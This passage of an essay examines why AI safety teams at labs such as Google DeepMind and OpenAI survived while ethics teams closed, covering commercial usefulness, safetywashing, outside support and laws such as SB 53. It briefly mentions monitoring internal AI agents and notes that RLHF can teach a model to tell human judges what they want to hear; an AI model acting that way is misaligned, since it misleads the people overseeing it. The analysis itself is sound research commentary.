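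Other members helped build probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and Google has put these into its products. They and Google's security teams have also built systems to monitor the AI agents the company uses internally. The team's interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, a technique meant to break a model's activity into parts people can understand. They tested it on practical tasks, got mostly poor results and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

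Shah and Farquhar justify the change on safety grounds. They think the models that will speed up AI research are probably similar enough to current ones for progress to carry over. Early choices may also shape later models. And if powerful AI arrives soon, the next few versions of Gemini may be the ones that matter, so someone has to align them.

A team that wanted to please the product groups would have made much the same change, so the change doesn't reveal the team's motive. Shah and Farquhar are also describing their own team's work, and they don't report how often Google rejected the team's advice. Still, their account shows that a safety team can now do much that a product group would want.

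### Which work should last?

If commercial usefulness explains which teams lasted, both ethics and safety work should have lasted when it improved a product or allowed the company to release it, but not when it only delayed a product or its benefits were far in the future. Usefulness has to be judged by what the work offered the company at the time, because otherwise anything that survived could easily be called useful.

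OpenAI's Superalignment team, which did expensive research on systems that did not yet exist, fits the rule that commercially useful teams were more likely to last. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, had also co-led the InstructGPT project, which improved OpenAI's product, but that record didn't get his next team the computing power it wanted. The company seems to have rewarded useful research without extending that support to the researcher's later work, although the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman had also weakened the team.

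Testing before release can delay a launch, but it can also give the company grounds to go ahead. If commercial usefulness explains which teams lasted, companies should keep testing but press for it to be quick, which is roughly what happened. OpenAI continued testing after it divided the Preparedness team's work among senior staff, but testers reportedly had only nine days for GPT-4o. At Google, according to Shah and Farquhar, their own team did much of the work under the company's safety framework in 2024, and a great many teams now work on it.

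Fairness tools have lasted where they are convenient. Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied built fairness measures into the systems engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so engineers can see the effect on fairness beside the effect on sales or use with almost no extra effort. The measures don't require anyone to respond, and a participant who had worked on one said that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

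Legal compliance fits this explanation best. It seldom improves a product and often slows it down, but a company that ignores it may face a large fine or be unable to sell the product. Some participants described whole teams that kept records of models to satisfy the law, or that worked on fairness in how a platform shows advertisements. But one participant, whose team had studied how to explain a model's decisions to users until it had to switch to compliance, felt that the team now served the company more than the users.

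Google's Responsible Innovation team is harder to explain. Its reviews helped clear products for release, yet Google split it up. The difference may be that Google needed these reviews only because of principles it had written itself and could drop, as it later did with two of them.

Published research gives a broader, though indirect, check. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release, while their attention to bias declined. The rule predicts this shift if alignment improves a model and bias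 research mostly finds fault with it.

Another of their results fits the commercial explanation less well. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in models already in use, a group that includes persuasion, medical and financial uses, invented facts and coding errors. Customers dislike invented facts and coding errors, so companies should want to study them. They may be doing so without publishing the results, which would make a count of papers a poor measure of the research they fund. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reasons not to publicise findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators, and cite evidence that companies increasingly keep research internal.

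Commercial usefulness is a better predictor of which work lasts than of which teams last. Google's Ethical AI team devised model cards, which the company's cloud division adopted, but Google still removed the team's leaders. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other parts of the company, where some of their skills were presumably still wanted. Useful work may even make a separate team easier to close, since a product group that values the work will want to do it itself.

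Google DeepMind also supports research that has no obvious use in Gemini today. Shah and Farquhar report that the team is still working on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the flaws in their arguments. Other members are developing a mathematical theory of what experiments can reveal about an AI system's beliefs and goals. The team's practical work may be why it is free to do this, or Google DeepMind's leaders may simply think the research is important. Superalignment had no comparable product work, so a team that mixes short-term and long-term research may be more likely to last than one that does only long-term research.

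### Is useful safety work just product development?

Some safety researchers doubt that the commercially useful part of their field should be called safety research. If companies count training a chatbot to please customers as safety research, then safety teams have lasted partly because they were doing ordinary product development.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Safetywashing*. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, so the criticism comes from inside the field. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single ability score. They checked whether the models that ranked high on ability also ranked high on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical,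 and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Whether people prefer the answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Hard science questions, used to study how people could supervise very capable AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
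| Social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resistance to telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two human-preference tests, which researchers often use to measure alignment, are about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary ability test is. A company can raise its score on them by building a more capable model, which it wanted to do anyway, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also describe, without endorsing, the argument that alignment in practice means "business alignment", fitting models to tasks such as summarising and writing code.

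A more capable model doesn't reliably do better on the bias tests, so a company that wants less bias has to work on it separately. CrowS-Pairs is also one of the two tests on which InstructGPT failed to improve. This helps explain why alignment so easily became part of product development while fairness remained extra work.

The objection is good but limited, because the correlations describe tests across many models and don't show whether a particular technique makes a particular model safer. Ren and colleagues similarly note that one measure of how well a model judges its own certainty may work for comparing techniques on a single model but mislead when used to compare different models. InstructGPT also made up fewer facts than a GPT-3 model of the same size, which was good for business and also improved safety if people act on what a model tells them.

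Safety researchers also reply that today's useful techniques are steps towards the ones that future systems will need. This is Shah and Farquhar's reason for working on Gemini, and OpenAI gave a similar one in August 2022. It called RLHF a building block for better methods and did not expect it to be enough for AGI. RLHF depends on people judging a model's answers, so when a task is too hard for them to judge, the model may learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI also admitted that its lessons might not carry over if future systems turned out to be very different.

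The reply is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction, and the people making that prediction work for companies that profit in the meantime. Spending on research that serves both safety and commercial purposes is therefore weak evidence of how much a company cares about safety. Measures that make a product worse for its customers are stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked, which no product team would have asked for because it made the model less useful to every honest biologist.

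## Does outside support explain the difference?

In an email published by Platformer, Timnit Gebru advised her colleagues to think about "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside", the day before Google ended her employment. She gave the example of the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress, which she believed had first made technology companies report the diversity of their staff.

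A team's external constituency is the people outside its company who can reward or punish the company for how it treats the team. They can withdraw labour it needs, give or withhold money, damage its reputation, or persuade governments to impose legal duties on it. If outside support explains why safety teams grew while ethics teams closed, safety teams should have had more powerful supporters than ethics teams by 2023.

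### Labour: the Gebru petition and the rival labs

Gebru's supporters published an open letter within days of her exit. When The Stanford Daily's *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru* appeared, over 2,000 Google employees and 3,000 people from universities, industry and civil society had signed. The final counts were 2,695 and 4,302, according to a later student petition, No Tech For Tyrants' *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, which repeated the letter's three demands:

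1. Jeff Dean, Megan Kacholia and others involved should meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they came to reject the paper.
2. Google should explain the decision to the public.
3. Google Research should commit itself to research integrity and academic freedom, with clear rules on how it reviews papers.

None of these demands would have given Gebru her job back.

About 2% of the roughly 135,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet, signed, and signing did not commit them to leave. The students went further and pledged not to take jobs at Google until it met the demands. Their petition shows 719 supporters. *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, by alphabetworkers, cites a VentureBeat report that computer scientists were starting to refuse to review Google's AI papers. But Google had no shortage of applicants, and losing a few reviewers could not stop it from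 publishing.

Google announced its response on 19 February 2021, the day it fired Margaret Mitchell. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity". Google said it would tie the pay of executives at vice-president level and above partly to diversity goals, streamline its process for publishing research, assign more staff to employee retention, and adopt new procedures for sensitive exits. It would not say what its inquiry had found, so it did not meet the second demand. The new publishing process related to the third, but researchers working on sensitive subjects soon found they had less freedom than before. Alex Hanna, then still on the team, wrote that there had been "zero accountability".

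The petition probably contributed to these changes, but it was only one of several pressures. The press covered the dispute heavily, and nine members of Congress wrote to Google about it. This attention led Google to change some policies, and perhaps to promise in May that it would double Marian Croak's group, but Google did not reinstate either leader of the team.

Safety researchers could threaten to quit more effectively than ethics researchers could, because rival labs wanted to hire them. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI in May 2024, and John Schulman followed that August. Each took years of knowledge to one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Ethics researchers could find other work too, as Mitchell did at Hugging Face, but Google lost less to competitors when they left.

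This bargaining power came partly from commercially useful skills. Leike had helped invent RLHF, which made OpenAI's models better products, so a rival had a business reason to hire him regardless of its views on extinction risk. Safety researchers whose skills don't improve the next model have less leverage when they threaten to leave.

The clearest example of labour power at a frontier lab is the staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The revolt helped to defeat Ilya Sutskever, a board member who also co-led the Superalignment safety team. The threat worked because nearly all the staff made it at once and had jobs waiting for them. The Superalignment team was far too small to make such a threat by itself.

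### Money: patrons, investors and customers

Wealthy people worried about catastrophic risk helped pay for the frontier labs in their early years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of work on extinction risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

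No ethics team had outside backers with a comparable position in its company. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for their ethics teams from their own revenue and did not need grants.

This support may help explain why safety had a secure place at the labs from the start. It explains later events poorly, because commercial investment soon far exceeded it. Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, more than 300 times the 2017 grant, and Karnofsky had left the board by then. A donor who once supplied a large part of a budget loses most of their influence when the budget grows that much.

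Philanthropy now helps safety teams mainly by paying for jobs outside the companies. Researchers who no longer want to work at a lab can join a non-profit, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. Ethics researchers also have this option, but on a smaller scale. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with money from charitable foundations, and Hanna and another Google employee, Dylan Baker, later joined her. Such jobs make it easier for researchers to quit, but they give companies little reason to keep their teams.

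Supporters of ethics work have also tried to influence companies as shareholders. In November 2021 the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a proposal for Alphabet to audit its effect on Black people and other minorities. In it, the foundation cited Gebru's firing and asked whether Google had retaliated against employees who complained of discrimination. The proposal could embarrass Alphabet, but the company's two founders hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force it to act.

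Customers have more money to withdraw than foundations do. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) examines what led companies to put more into responsible AI, a term it uses mainly for fairness, bias and ethics. It draws on interviews held between July and September 2023 with 16 people from 13 companies, ranging from start-ups with fewer than 100 employees to banks and manufacturers with more than 50,000. Thirteen of the 16 mentioned customers. Someone at a bank said that customers would trust it less if it damaged its brand, and someone at a small hiring company said it would win no business unless people from underserved communities trusted it.

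Those customers can switch providers fairly easily. People find it much harder to stop using a search engine or an advertising platform over its unfair treatment of another group, and most of the teams that closed between 2020 and 2023 worked at companies with such products. Several participants also said that responsible AI work had more resources when the economy was good and struggled to grow, or even continue, when the economy was bad. One doubted that any company would care much about the subject "until it starts hurting their wallets".

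### Reputation: the fear of bad press

Every participant in the study said that companies feared bad publicity. Six kept examples of other companies' failures to show reluctant colleagues, because a real scandal was more persuasive than a principle. Nearly all participants also mentioned legal compliance. Wang and colleagues found that the motives people most often called powerful were publicity and regulation.

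Fear of bad press can also make a company keep quiet. One participant's company was working on fairness but would not discuss the work or do anything visible, in case journalists criticised it for falling short. Another said companies worried even about weak lawsuits, because litigation might force them to hand over embarrassing documents. The Microsoft memo about living artists was one such document.

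Generative AI made the public more aware of AI's harms, but it also gave companies a stronger reason to hurry. One participant said responsible AI got "less momentum than the business". Seven participants thought the widely reported cuts to ethics teams had given their own employers a chance to stand out by handling ethics better. So closing a team did damage a company's reputation somewhat, and competitors noticed. But one participant pointed out that a company can claim to be responsible without doing much, because "no one agrees on what's enough".

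The study is a limited test of outside support. Wang and colleagues recruited partly through people they knew, and two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells services in this field. They asked what had raised the priority of the work, not what saves a team from closure. Still, it is informative that none of the 16 participants brought up protests or other collective action by employees, although the Gebru petition was less than three years old.

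Supporters of both kinds of team damaged their companies' reputations. After Gebru left, civil-society groups argued in a joint statement published by Global Witness that her firing exposed the fragility of Google's commitment to AI ethics. After Leike complained publicly and the press reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, OpenAI changed the agreements and formed a Safety and Security Committee. In each case the company apologised or adopted new procedures, but these steps did not bring back Gebru or the Superalignment team.

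### Governments: from AI safety to security

Safety teams gained important new support in 2023, when governments began to study catastrophic risk themselves. Britain's choices resembled those of the companies. Techopedia's *Speed Over Safety* reports that the government disbanded an advisory board on AI ethics that year, which had dealt with AI in areas such as welfare and policing. The government was also setting up the Frontier AI Taskforce, under the investor Ian Hogarth, to study severe risks from advanced AI. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the world's first publicly backed institute of its kind. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

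These institutes gave safety teams partners in government. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has worked with the British institute since its founding to test the company's most capable models. In December 2025 the two agreed to do more research together, with the company sharing models, data and ideas. This gives a lab a reason to employ safety researchers, because the work requires their expertise. But the cooperation is voluntary, and the British institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model or closing a team.

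Political support for AI ethics weakened sharply in the United States in 2025. President Donald Trump's administration campaigned against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which try to improve the representation and treatment of disadvantaged groups. In July Trump extended the campaign to AI with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and cited DEI as an example of the ideology to exclude. Companies that adjusted a model to treat groups more equally now had to consider whether the government would consider the result "woke".

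Google had already dropped its "aspirational goals" for the make-up of its workforce, telling employees in February, according to Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025). HR Grapevine's *Google ends diversity hiring targets in latest DEI U-turn* (2025) adds that Alphabet's annual report, published the same day, dropped a commitment to make DEI "part of everything we do". Four years earlier, diversity goals had been part of Google's response to the protests over Gebru. It is unclear whether executives' pay still depended on such goals by 2025. The episode still shows that a company can easily take back a concession that no law requires.

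Both governments also renamed their safety institutes. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025), and the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work wouldn't change.

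Critics objected to Britain's change for different reasons. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, feared that harms the government had promised to address through its AI agency would now go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the agency's new partnership with a defence laboratory because it thought using frontier AI for defence carried serious security risks.

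The new British remit covers some present harms as well as future ones. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) named chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which AI already makes easier. A ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) still allowed that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them. The institute's 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind also covers AI's effect on jobs and AI that harms its users' wellbeing while following their instructions correctly. The government explicitly excluded harms such as unfair treatment by an ordinary company or public body.

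In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. MeriTalk quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI. Its parent agency, NIST (2025), said it would also be the industry's main government contact for testing.

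Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, considers this a real shift from reducing long-term risk to prioritizing innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the core mission continuing under a new name. Both can be right, because tests for weapons and hacking, a large part of safety teams' work, survived, but speculative dangers such as loss of control had no obvious place among "demonstrable risks".

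After 2025, safety teams could present much of their work as national security, while ethics teams were studying a subject that one government had dropped and another was attacking. This shift may have made companies less willing to rebuild ethics teams, but it can't explain why they closed them, because all seven cases between 2020 and January 2024 came before it.

### Law: rules without a team

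Ethics teams have long had some help from the law. American law forbids discrimination in employment, housing and lending whether or not a company uses AI, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that a legal requirement was the strongest argument an ethics specialist could make. But some participants in Wang and colleagues' study could not measure unfairness properly because legal rules restricted the collection of facts such as race or gender. One team recorded people's pronouns instead.

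The anti-discrimination laws remain in force, but the federal government now enforces them less against "disparate impact", in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. Bias in AI usually takes this form, since few developers instruct a model to discriminate. Private citizens can still sue under several of these laws.

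Laws against AI discrimination have had a slower start. Colorado passed one in 2024 that covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The law firm Latham & Watkins contrasts it with California's law on frontier models, which regulates the development of the most advanced models more than their later uses. Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its law from February to June 2026.

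Safety teams, by contrast, got laws aimed directly at the risks they study, such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lists three outside groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode began as a student campaign against an algorithm for deciding who gets bail, so support for the law extended beyond people who had always worried about catastrophe.

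AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

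A model that rejected a million qualified job applicants because of their race would not meet this definition. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't cover the military uses that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over.

SB 53 does not require a company to keep a safety team. It requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" that make sure the company follows its own rules, but the company can choose who does this work. If its framework gave a particular team a duty, closing that team might count as a material change, which the company would have to publish and justify. A company can avoid this by not naming a team in its framework.

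The law protects individual staff better than it protects teams. If an employee's job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, the company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must normally share those concerns with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

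This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak nine months after the law took effect, and he says it was because of how he had communicated with METR. Even if his account is right, this part of the law might not cover those communications.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, came closer to protecting an office inside the company, but only in its first version. That version, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, would have made companies name senior staff responsible for compliance and have an outside auditor check every year whether those staff had real power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according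 to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributes the cuts made before the December signing to a clash between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, largely follows California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, amended |
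|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation to keep a safety team | No | No | No |
| Named senior staff responsible for compliance | No | Yes | No, only contacts for officials' questions |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
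| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | 5% of the cost of computing used to train the company's frontier models | $1 million |

The first New York version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so its highest fine would have been at least $5 million, and far more for the largest labs. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Both laws may also be vulnerable to federal action. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Trump had recently issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation.

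### Did outside support save any team?

Most of this outside support came too late to explain why safety teams grew. They were already growing in 2021 and 2022, before any government had set up a safety institute and well before SB 53. Of the advantages described above, only rich patrons and rival employers were in place early enough to help cause that growth. The later ones arrived as OpenAI's safety teams began to lose ground. The company closed Superalignment six months after Britain founded its institute. In July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect, it divided up the Preparedness team's work, though it denies that this was a closure.

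The rival-lab option also had a weakness, because a researcher's threat to leave gives a company a reason to treat the team well only until the researcher leaves. OpenAI closed Superalignment after Leike and Sutskever had resigned. Their departures hurt OpenAI by giving competitors valuable people and producing weeks of bad press, but this did not prevent the closure.

Outside support also can't explain why the labs behaved so differently. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI recruited from the same small group of researchers, and the same journalists covered them. Yet OpenAI closed several teams, Google DeepMind enlarged its team, and xAI hardly built one. These differences must come largely from inside the companies.

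Outside support may still have affected how companies closed teams. OpenAI moved the remaining members of Superalignment to other jobs instead of laying them off, offered Miles Brundage funding when he left, and publicly denied disbanding Preparedness. A company that expected no criticism would have had less reason to do these things. But Microsoft and Meta also moved most of their ethics staff to other groups and told reporters that the work would continue, so any such advantage was not unique to safety teams.

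The best evidence for this explanation would be a company that planned to close a team but kept it because outsiders objected. No such case is on the public record for either kind of team, although a company that changed its mind early would have little reason to announce it. The nearest example involves an ethics team. After the protests over Gebru, Google promised to enlarge its responsible AI group, though it may not have kept the promise.
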